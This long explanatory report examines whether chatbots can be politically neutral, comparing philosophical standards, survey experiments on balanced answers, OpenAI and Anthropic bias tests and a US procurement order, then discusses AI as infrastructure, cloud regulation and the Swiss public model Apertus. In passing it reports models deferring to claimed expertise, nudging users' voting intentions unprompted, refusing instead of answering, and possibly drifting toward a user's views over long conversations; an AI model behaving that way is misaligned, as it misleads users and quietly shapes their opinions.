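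Some deference is sensible. A doctor's opinion about a diagnosis is evidence, and a model that ignored it would often do worse. But a model usually can't check whether the person typing is a doctor, and it may defer even when it could have worked out the answer alone. If an official pastes in a specialist's conclusion and asks a chatbot to check it, the chatbot might simply agree. Leaving the specialist's title out of the prompt, or asking for the model's own answer first, would be an easy precaution.

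The same test would work for named sources, such as newspapers and ministries, if researchers changed only the name attached to a claim. It would not detect the influence that Waight and colleagues studied, because a reposted article may no longer name the ministry behind it when a model learns from it.

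## Can a language model be neutral on contested questions?

A developer can try to make a language model's answers neutral, whatever leanings the model picked up in training. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The chatbot can meet one of three standards of neutrality and fail the others. Neutrality of aim means the developer does not intend to push people either way. Neutrality of treatment means the chatbot explains the arguments for and against with equal care. Neutrality of effect means people who read the answer are no more likely to favour one side than they were before.

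### Aim, treatment and effect

Political philosophers first drew distinctions like these for governments. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) recounts how John Rawls described neutrality of aim, in which a state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine" (a person's general view of life and of right and wrong) over another. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was out of reach, because any set of basic institutions influences which ways of life attract followers. Will Kymlicka similarly separated neutral consequences from neutral justification. If a government protects religious freedom, some churches will grow and others will lose members, but the government's reasons can still be neutral as long as it doesn't protect freedom because it thinks one church is better.

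Chatbots also affect what people believe. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The conversations made people of all political leanings up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them.

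A developer could try to remove this effect by adjusting a model until the average shift in voting intentions was zero. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that this would backfire, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a model trained to prevent any change would have to hide those reasons, argue against them or lie. If the evidence on some question favoured one side, the model would have to treat that side worse to have no effect. The models could have shifted people towards Biden with good arguments or by leaving things out, so Stray doesn't count the shift itself as proof of bias.

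A developer can have neutral aims, but they don't guarantee much about how its model will behave. An American company with no political aims can still sell a model that praises the Chinese government in Chinese, because of the text the model learned from. Outsiders also can't observe a developer's aims directly. It is easier to check whether a model treats opposing sides alike, since anyone can ask it matching questions and compare the answers.

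Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible for any AI system. The ideal of neutrality favours tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is a position too, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from biased data, and because their answers vary by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

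These arguments are not equally strong. If neutrality depends on tolerance, a model can't be neutral between tolerance and intolerance, but it might still be neutral between two tolerant people who disagree about the minimum wage. Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that neutral justification may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. The argument about the middle counts against a chatbot that recommends a compromise of $11 an hour, but not against one that explains both positions. The argument about silence is harder to answer and is a good reason not to treat a refusal as neutral.

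The philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A developer who can't make a perfectly neutral model can still make a more neutral one.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems that people use.

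| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users learn nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Users may be confused, or take a fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Answers get long, and somebody must decide what is reasonable |
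| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | It can't tailor its help |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | It may reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
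| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users may be confused, and most models have leaned the same way |

It is hard for a chatbot to be neutral by avoiding a question. For example, if someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the chatbot could reply that schools currently get 30%, but the user might think it was endorsing that figure.

Some of these techniques are incompatible. Under reflective neutrality, a chatbot could tell a conservative that taxes are too high and a liberal that they are too low, which uniform neutrality rules out. The chatbot treats the two users alike in one sense, because each gets an answer that suits them, but few people would call it neutral about taxes.

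Fisher and colleagues therefore match techniques to kinds of question. They think a model should refuse harmful requests, give several views on political opinions, and answer directly about voting procedures and universal human rights. They tested four models, all now old, against this scheme. GPT-4o gave several views for 99.3% of the political-opinion prompts, but answered the human rights prompts directly only 64.6% of the time. On human rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. The figures are rough because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checks found only 75% agreement.

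The human-rights results show that a model can also present too many sides. This is a fault only if the question is not really contested, and the researchers decided which questions were contested themselves when they chose the technique for each kind of question.

They also suggest that developers publish a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a system's leanings on economic and social questions and describes its training data and the people who evaluated it. Each system would need several labels, because a model's leanings can differ between countries and languages.

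### Maximum equal approval

Reasonable pluralism does not specify which of many two-sided answers a model should give. Stray proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view. Under this proposal, the best answer is approved by the same percentage of people on both sides, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

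Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer about gun control, while 60% of each side approve of another. If the sides are the same size, both answers average 60% approval, but the second ranks higher because both sides approve of it equally.

Equal approval isn't enough, however. A refusal that 20% of each side approve of is just as equal as the 60–60 answer, but it fails Stray's test because both sides like it less. Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, offers a looser test. Ideally all sides agree that a neutral text represents them fairly, and failing that, it should annoy them all equally. The refusal would pass the fallback part of Sanger's test.

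*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally, with s₁ and s₂ as the two sides' approval of an answer. The rule first excludes every answer for which some alternative has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, the rule selects the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. If someone wrote an answer that got 70% and 65%, it would replace the 60–60 answer because both sides prefer it, and beat the 80–40 answer because its gap is smaller.

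The rule can be wasteful when there are few answers to choose from. If one answer has 85% approval from one side and 59% from the other, and a second has 60% from each, the rule picks the second, which loses 25 points on one side to gain one on the other. Stray and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in principle, because small changes of wording should produce answers in between.

A more serious problem is that the rule can reward distrust. Suppose an even-handed answer gets 70% approval from one side but only 50% from the other, because people on the second side dislike AI. An answer slanted towards the second side might get 58% from both, and it would win under the rule. An organised group could exploit this by disapproving of everything that didn't favour it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises the related objection that using AI to find points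 of agreement tends to ignore that politics involves organised factions competing for power.

### Which answers did both sides approve of?

To test the rule, Stray and colleagues picked 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, school vouchers and mass deportation. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of leading models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each argued for one side, and the third was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

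The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans and showed each person four answers, each on a different issue, without naming the model. Participants gave their own position on each issue and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), not the percentage of people who approved. The last column gives the share of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

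| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
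| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's pleased both about equally on average but won no issues, because on 19 of the 20, another answer pleased one side more and the other no less. The leanings varied by issue. Most of the default answers pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, and Grok leaned liberal on abortion but conservative on deportation.

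On average, people's approval fell by less than 10% when they got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side. But it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

When people were asked whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, they rated answers that argued their own side at least as highly as balanced ones, which scored up to 2% lower on average. So people are poor at noticing a slant in their own favour, which is a good reason to survey people on both sides, as Stray's rule requires.

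The study shows that a simple format, which any developer could adopt, gets similar approval from both sides, but not that GPT-5.4 is neutral by default. Participants judged answers to other people's questions, and someone who had angrily asked the question might have less patience with a paragraph for the other side. The study also didn't measure neutrality of effect, since it didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

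An earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans, and it also found a liberal slant. According to Stanford's business school, people trusted answers with more neutral wording and were more willing to use the models that gave them. These answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful".

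But a developer could use that finding to make a model sound neutral without changing what it favours. Neuman warns that post-training can give a model a calm, institutional vocabulary that makes it seem wise, and that a single moderate answer can hide that people hold incompatible values. Giving each side its own paragraph hides less of this disagreement than a blended answer does, because readers can see what each side thinks.

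### Facts, small factions and the choice of sides

Approval is a poor guide when a question has a correct answer. Suppose someone asks whether human activity is causing climate change. A plain, accurate answer might get 90% approval from one side and 25% from the other, while a vague answer gets 55% from both. Under Stray's rule, the vague answer would be the better one. Hall concedes that studies of perceived slant have a similar weakness, because an answer that users think is neutral may not be correct.

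Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions. They also predict that the rule would favour accuracy, because people would mark down misleading arguments from the other side. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the effect might not help with the climate question. People who accept the science may already have marked down the vague answer, which could be why it gets only 55% from them.

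They add that most real controversies mix facts with values. In the minimum wage debate, for example, people disagree partly about how many jobs a rise would eliminate. But this mixture is a reason to separate facts from values as far as possible. A model could report the evidence on jobs whether or not people approve, and use equal approval to decide how to present the disagreement about what matters more. Someone would still have to judge which facts are settled.

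Small groups cause a different problem. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 might believe that the council is poisoning the water. One answer satisfies 90% of the other residents and 10% of this faction, or 8,920 people in all. Another satisfies half of each group, or 5,000 people. If the faction counts as a side, the rule selects the second answer, which satisfies 40 more people in the faction but 3,960 fewer of the other residents.

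Stray and colleagues think giving minorities some extra weight is an advantage, because minorities often have less power. To exclude very small factions, they suggest a method that looks for clusters of opinion in the population. If a model can present k sides and there are n people, the method guarantees representation to every like-minded group of at least n/k people. With five sides, a group in the town of 10,000 would need 2,000 members to be guaranteed a place. The faction of 100 would be guaranteed one only if the model presented 100 sides.

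This handles the faction well, but someone has to choose k, and the method counts people rather than reasons. A false belief would qualify as a side if a third of the town shared it, while a correct view held by only a few engineers would not be guaranteed a place. Stray and colleagues accept that the false belief would qualify, arguing that a view with that much support is no longer fringe and that factions shut out of democratic debate may attack democracy. They allow exceptions, such as for incitement to violence.

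Someone must also decide what the sides disagree about. The researchers used one survey question to define the sides on each issue. On guns, the sides were people who want stricter controls and people who want to protect broad Second Amendment rights, so someone who wants both has to pick one. On abortion, one side includes both people who think it should be legal in every case and people who think it should be legal only in most cases. An answer could please that side on average while leaving out one of these views.

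Only Americans rated the answers, although a carbon tax also affects people abroad, and an answer balanced between American conservatives and liberals could look one-sided elsewhere. The study did improve on a single left–right scale, since people's opinions on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall.

Critics of formal equality also object that treating a powerful side and an oppressed one alike helps to preserve the oppression. Stray and colleagues reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring one side would drive the other to a different chatbot. The second point is persuasive if the aim is a source of information that everyone trusts, but less so to someone who thinks a chatbot should above all help people who have been wronged.

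### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

Developers have mostly tested how models treat contested questions, and they use AI models rather than people as judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

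A version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did. Stray and colleagues also found that charged questions lowered approval, so a test using only politely worded questions would make models look better than they are.

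OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. If one answer in a thousand were political, almost a tenth of those answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposing sides, such as a request for an argument for Democratic health policy and another for Republican health policy. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The test also records how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

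In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four very small. It also found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, and it tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the comparison with GPT-5 is imperfect. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed.

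Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, including of its own answers. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The models may agree more because they apply the instructions consistently, or because they both overlook things that people don't.

The two graders' disagreements were partly about what even-handedness is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's stricter reading seems better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay and gets a polite summary has been treated worse than someone who gets the essay.

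Stray and colleagues criticise company tests as proprietary, limited to the American left and right, and not based on human judgement. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions so others can rerun the test. The other two are fair, and Anthropic admits the focus on American politics. Anthropic also tested only single answers to short prompts, so a model that gradually came to agree with a user during a long conversation could get a high score.

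The company tests and the user studies measure different things. Anthropic's test mainly measures whether a model will help both sides when they ask, while Stray's study measures what people think of a model's answer to an open question. In that study, a newer Claude model's default answers got 0.06 more approval from liberals than from conservatives, although its predecessors had scored 94–95% for even-handedness. Both results could be right, since a model might write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when nobody tells it which side to take.

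Political pressure gives companies a reason to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic has continued the testing, and a safety report it published in June 2026 includes a section on political bias and even-handedness.

### The American rule for government purchases

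In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) summarises the order's two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

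In a December 2025 memo, M-26-04, the White House's budget office explained how to apply the order. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, the system or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of training or the results of bias tests.

The Pentagon added contract templates in October 2026. Officials use one to choose how much transparency a purchase needs. Another lists the documents bidders must provide to show compliance, and a third contains terms for the contract itself. Military departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory.

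The Pentagon acknowledges in its guidance that a vendor close to the original developer will usually know more than one further down the supply chain. This limits the rule, because a reseller could honestly declare that it had added no political slant without knowing whether the developer had.

There is a good case for the part of the rule about intended slant, because officials who use a chatbot to summarise public comments or draft a policy can't correct for a slant they don't know about. It is possible to follow, since it covers only the judgements that developers build in on purpose, not every effect a model has on its readers. It also allows officials to ask for a one-sided argument, and developers to keep an ideological judgement in a model if users can easily find out about it. In Fisher's terms, the rule combines neutrality of aim with transparency.

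The ban covers only intentional judgements, so it leaves a lot out. A model that picked up a leaning from state media without its developer's knowledge would not break it. An agency that cared about such leanings would have to ask for test results as well as documents about the developer's intentions.

The main objection is that the order takes a side. Stray's study includes whether employers should promote diversity, equity and inclusion among its 20 contested issues, with a liberal and a conservative position. The order names the liberal position as its example of a dogma and gives no conservative example. Its introduction also lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. By Rawls's standard of aim, a government that singles out one side's view in this way isn't neutral.

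Defenders can fairly reply that DEI is only an example, and that the ban on partisan judgements applies equally to a model built to disparage diversity programmes. But vendors also have to guess how officials will enforce the ban, and DEI is the only example they have. A cautious vendor would probably worry more about an answer that seemed too friendly to diversity programmes than about one that seemed too hostile.

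The example could also conflict with the requirement to be truthful. Suppose an official asks why the hospital software that used spending as a proxy for illness put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. A full answer would mention discrimination by doctors, which the researchers gave as one possible reason for lower spending on Black patients. A vendor worried about the order might train its model to leave that out.

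Officials could adapt Anthropic's method to check the order's wording by replacing DEI with a conservative cause and asking whether they would still call the sentence neutral. If they wouldn't, they could delete the example and the list of ideas in the introduction without changing the ban on hidden partisan judgements.

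## Who should own and control AI that works as infrastructure

Officials who dislike a chatbot's leanings can switch to another if a good alternative exists and they can afford the move. Otherwise, purchasing rules like those in the United States give them little power over their supplier. People who describe AI as infrastructure often worry about this dependence, and some conclude that governments should regulate AI as they do railways or own it as they do water mains.

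### Is AI infrastructure?

Susan Leigh Star defined infrastructure by how people relate to it in practice. Lawyers and economists look for other features: many activities depend on it, it costs a lot to build before it serves its first customer, few firms supply it, customers find it hard to switch, and it affects people who neither buy nor sell it.

High fixed costs can create a natural monopoly, a market in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each user. One firm with 100 million users has to recover $11 per user, while two firms with 50 million users each have to recover $21 per user. If the cost of training falls to $50 million, one firm has to recover $1.50 per user and two firms have to recover $2, so a second firm has a much better chance of surviving.

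Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has natural monopoly characteristics. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing (renting time on other firms' computers), models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application uses an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud, which needs chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. The marks of infrastructure are much clearer in some layers than in others, as this rough assessment shows:

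| | Chips | Cloud | Base models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many activities depend on it | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Sometimes |
| High fixed cost | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the most capable | Usually not |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Costly switching | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Varies |
| Effects on third parties | Mostly indirect | Mostly indirect | Yes | Often severe |

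A few firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, dominate chip production, according to Narechania (2025) in *The AI Technology Stack*. Buyers also depend on foreign governments. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering (SATW), says that Switzerland was fortunate to have bought chips for its public supercomputer before the United States restricted their export.

Cloud computing is nearly as concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, with 26% going to Amazon, 19% to Microsoft and 16% to Google. These figures cover all cloud services, not only AI. The three companies' joint share was 61%, barely changed from 62% a year earlier, even though the market had grown by 55%. Google gained the three points that Amazon lost, so they do compete with one another. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top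 ten for the first time, with only 2% and 3%, and the analyst behind the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit.

European law has begun to treat the cloud as something that other businesses can't easily do without. On 8 December 2026 the EU named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest digital platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The reasons include that industries from healthcare to retail rely on the two clouds as "important gateways" and that both companies have led the market for nearly two decades (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026). The Commission also found that proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave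 (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*).

The companies have six months to comply with duties such as helping customers move their data, and face fines of up to 10% of global turnover if they don't. The Commission is still investigating how well the Act can regulate cloud services (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The decision covers cloud services but doesn't cover the AI models that run on them.

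Base models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, are less clearly infrastructure. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars, according to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025). But Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. Many developers also let anyone download their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so a customer can run the model without the developer's permission.

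Switching models can be practical too. The Swiss canton of Ticino decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, a public model, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Translation is a fairly easy case, because staff can give two models the same document and compare the results. An agency that used a model to help decide benefit claims would have to test the new model for errors and assumptions again.

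Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem of concentration. An open model still needs chips and usually a cloud, and a cloud company can favour its own products. For example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database that others had developed. Openness can also help a dominant firm. Meta released PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building models, and can now easily adopt what others build with it.

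These arguments remain stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models. A city can now choose from many reasonably good models, though few suppliers still offer the very best.

Most AI applications aren't infrastructure for the organisations that buy them. Amsterdam, for example, could abandon Smart Check after a pilot. But someone who needed welfare in Amsterdam couldn't apply to another office that scored applicants differently. Being able to switch systems easily helps the buyers, who are usually not the people being scored.

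### Competition and user choice

Competition might deal with hidden values by letting people choose among them. Someone who thinks one chatbot is too liberal can use another, and no central authority has to decide which leanings are acceptable.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes a way to offer this choice within a single product. Communities would write "value profiles" that software can read, and users would switch them on or off for different purposes. A profile for fair commerce might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Members who disagreed with their community could copy its profile and change it. Every profile would have to respect basic rules drawn from human rights and existing law.

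This is an untested design, and Mayer admits that it could divide people into hardened "value-silos", favour well-funded communities and burden users with too many settings. People also can't choose to avoid a leaning they don't know about. For example, a user who doesn't realise that a chatbot is assuming American law has no reason to look for a profile that corrects it.

Competition is an even weaker remedy when the customer is not the person affected. The American hospital software had many rivals, but the industry judged these products by how well they predicted cost, so a company that predicted illness instead might have done worse. Narechania and Sitaraman think more competition could improve products such as biased facial recognition, because police would have alternatives, but they concede that neither competition nor regulation is sure to cure bias. Police might still choose the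 cheapest product rather than the fairest.

Mayer proposes that police departments using software to predict crime be required to publish their priorities in a standard form, for instance a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor offences. Officials could then test rival products against those priorities before buying one. The proposal doesn't depend on suspects having a choice, and it would make a department's stated aims easier to challenge. But if the department's crime records were skewed, a product could follow the published weights exactly and still send officers to the wrong places.

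### Utility rules

Governments have long imposed special rules on private railways, telephone companies and other firms that many people depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman want to adapt several of these rules to AI.

One option is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. Under America's Hepburn Act of 1906, railways could not carry commodities other than timber for companies in which they had a stake. Without such a rule, a railway that owned a mine could give the mine's rivals worse service. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from selling their own models and applications, so they would have no reason to disadvantage those of other companies.

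A milder rule would let a cloud company keep its other businesses but require it to serve everyone on equal terms and publish its prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this harder to enforce than separation. A regulator can check separation just by finding out whether a company is in a forbidden business, but checking equal treatment means comparing prices and service for many customers, some of whom may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

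Governments could also make switching easier by requiring AI companies to offer a common way for software to connect to their models, much as telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider.

These rules could protect a variety of models, including ones for languages and communities that the largest companies neglect. But equal access to a model doesn't make the model neutral. Electricity is the same whatever the customer's language or politics, so a company that sells it to everybody at a published price treats its customers alike. A language model can be available to everybody on the same terms and still serve some people worse, for instance by giving answers based on the wrong country's rules. Computing power is much more like electricity than a language model is, which is a good reason to apply utility rules to cloud providers before applying them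 to models.

Supporters of utility rules can reply that regulators have always been able to set standards for quality as well as price and access. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest regulating whichever layer causes a problem. If poor training data made a model unreliable, it might be best to regulate the companies that store and process the data. This is a good reply where people agree on what counts as an error. For political questions, a regulator would first have to define a good answer, and utility law offers little help with that.

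Even access rules can require value judgements. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that cloud companies could be open to everyone, but also that making them liable for what customers do could lead them to screen out bad actors. A company that screens customers has to decide which uses are acceptable, but one that must serve everyone will serve some people who do harm. A legislature could write the exceptions to open access itself, which would at least make them public.

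In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue for a right of access to AI rather than rules for suppliers. They point out that companies train AI largely on knowledge that the public produced. They compare AI to a public library and object that the EU's AI Act doesn't guarantee citizens access to it. They also expect access to shrink as demand outgrows energy supplies and networks. To illustrate future demand, they assume that 1.47 billion people could each send 60 requests a second at peak times, which seems far too high, but their argument about public knowledge doesn't depend on that figure. However, a right to use one model would give everybody the same defaults, unlike a library, which holds books that disagree with one another.

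### Public ownership and Apertus

Switzerland has built its own model. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. They trained it for several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs. SwissCommunity reports that one critic, the journalist François Pilet, put the total cost at ten million francs and called the result "a modern art performance". Even that would be a small fraction of what the most expensive models cost.

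Apertus is unusually open. Anyone can download its weights, inspect its training data and code, and adapt it for research or business. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and dialects of Swiss German.

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre's own account, describes a Basel newsroom that uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. AI Singapore adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could find out exactly what data had gone into the model.

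Many users still prefer commercial models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers but still lagged in sticking to its sources, and has not used Apertus in client projects. Openness probably explains part of the gap, because the developers limited themselves to public data that outsiders can check. The developers say Apertus isn't meant to compete with the most advanced private models.

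Apertus isn't meant to be free of values either. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, says in USI's *Apertus* that the aim was to give answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy. According to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the developers tried to achieve this by writing a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles, on subjects such as preventing harm, respecting people's autonomy and keeping humans in control. They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each one.

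About 91% of the answers were "usually" or "always", and average agreement was 97.3% after the researchers excluded people who were neutral or unsure. This is weaker support than it sounds, because hardly anyone opposes courtesy or accurate information, and people who accept the same principle can disagree about what it requires. The respondents also commented on a finished text rather than helping to write it. They ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first among the articles, and collective decision-making, a Swiss tradition that the Charter draws on, among the least important.

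The developers then used the Swiss Charter to train Apertus. For controversial questions, they gave the full text to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the Charter. For other questions, they used ratings from a model built on Meta's Llama. They trained Apertus towards the answers with higher ratings. To check Qwen's ratings, the developers tested it on answers that it had deliberately made progressively worse. That test can show whether Qwen gives worse answers lower ratings, but not whether Swiss people would agree with its ratings on abortion or immigration.

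Public ownership didn't keep stereotypes out of Apertus. Journalists asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it produced a 30-year-old man from Zurich. For a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it produced a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. Two answers can't show how common such stereotypes are, but Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that one of the main developers told the journalists the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang says that transparency can expose the assumptions behind filtering and training but can't settle them.

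More generally, public ownership could replace a company's priorities with a government's. Australia's government, which ran Robodebt, and the Dutch tax authorities, which ran the childcare model, both put recovering money ahead of treating people fairly. A government that owned a popular chatbot could also influence its answers more directly than by controlling the newspapers that private models learn from.

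Defenders of public AI have several replies. A public model can be one option among many, and Narechania and Sitaraman want public services to compete with private ones rather than replace them. Switzerland doesn't make anybody use Apertus, so a user who distrusts it can use another model. Voters can also remove a government, whereas most users have no vote in the company that makes their chatbot. Because Apertus is open, outsiders could examine any later version and keep using the old one if they disliked the changes.

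The reply about openness is persuasive, but it supports open models more than public ownership. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* notes that the American non-profit Ai2 publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, although Ai2 isn't under public control and relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. A state could also own a model and keep its data secret. The reply about voting is stronger when citizens can see what the government changed, but voting does little to protect a minority that most voters are happy to see investigated.

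Public money doesn't guarantee public control. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that the British and American governments increasingly deal with AI companies as customers and partners rather than as regulators. Narechania and Sitaraman had a similar concern about an American plan to give researchers access to computing power. They feared that if the government bought it from the three big cloud companies, the plan would strengthen the firms it was supposed to offer an alternative to.

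Current AI, an organisation founded at a Paris summit in 2025, is trying to build a public alternative on a larger scale. It is raising $2.5 billion over five years, and contributors built its first chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Reusing a public model saves a lot of money, but the model's leanings may carry over into every product built on it.

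### Shared control over values

The people affected by a system could instead help to decide which values are built into it. Cooperatives let them do this through ownership. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that universities, non-profits and government could jointly own a research cloud, or that people who contribute data to a model could earn a stake in it. Members would then have votes, which would give them more say than a survey would.

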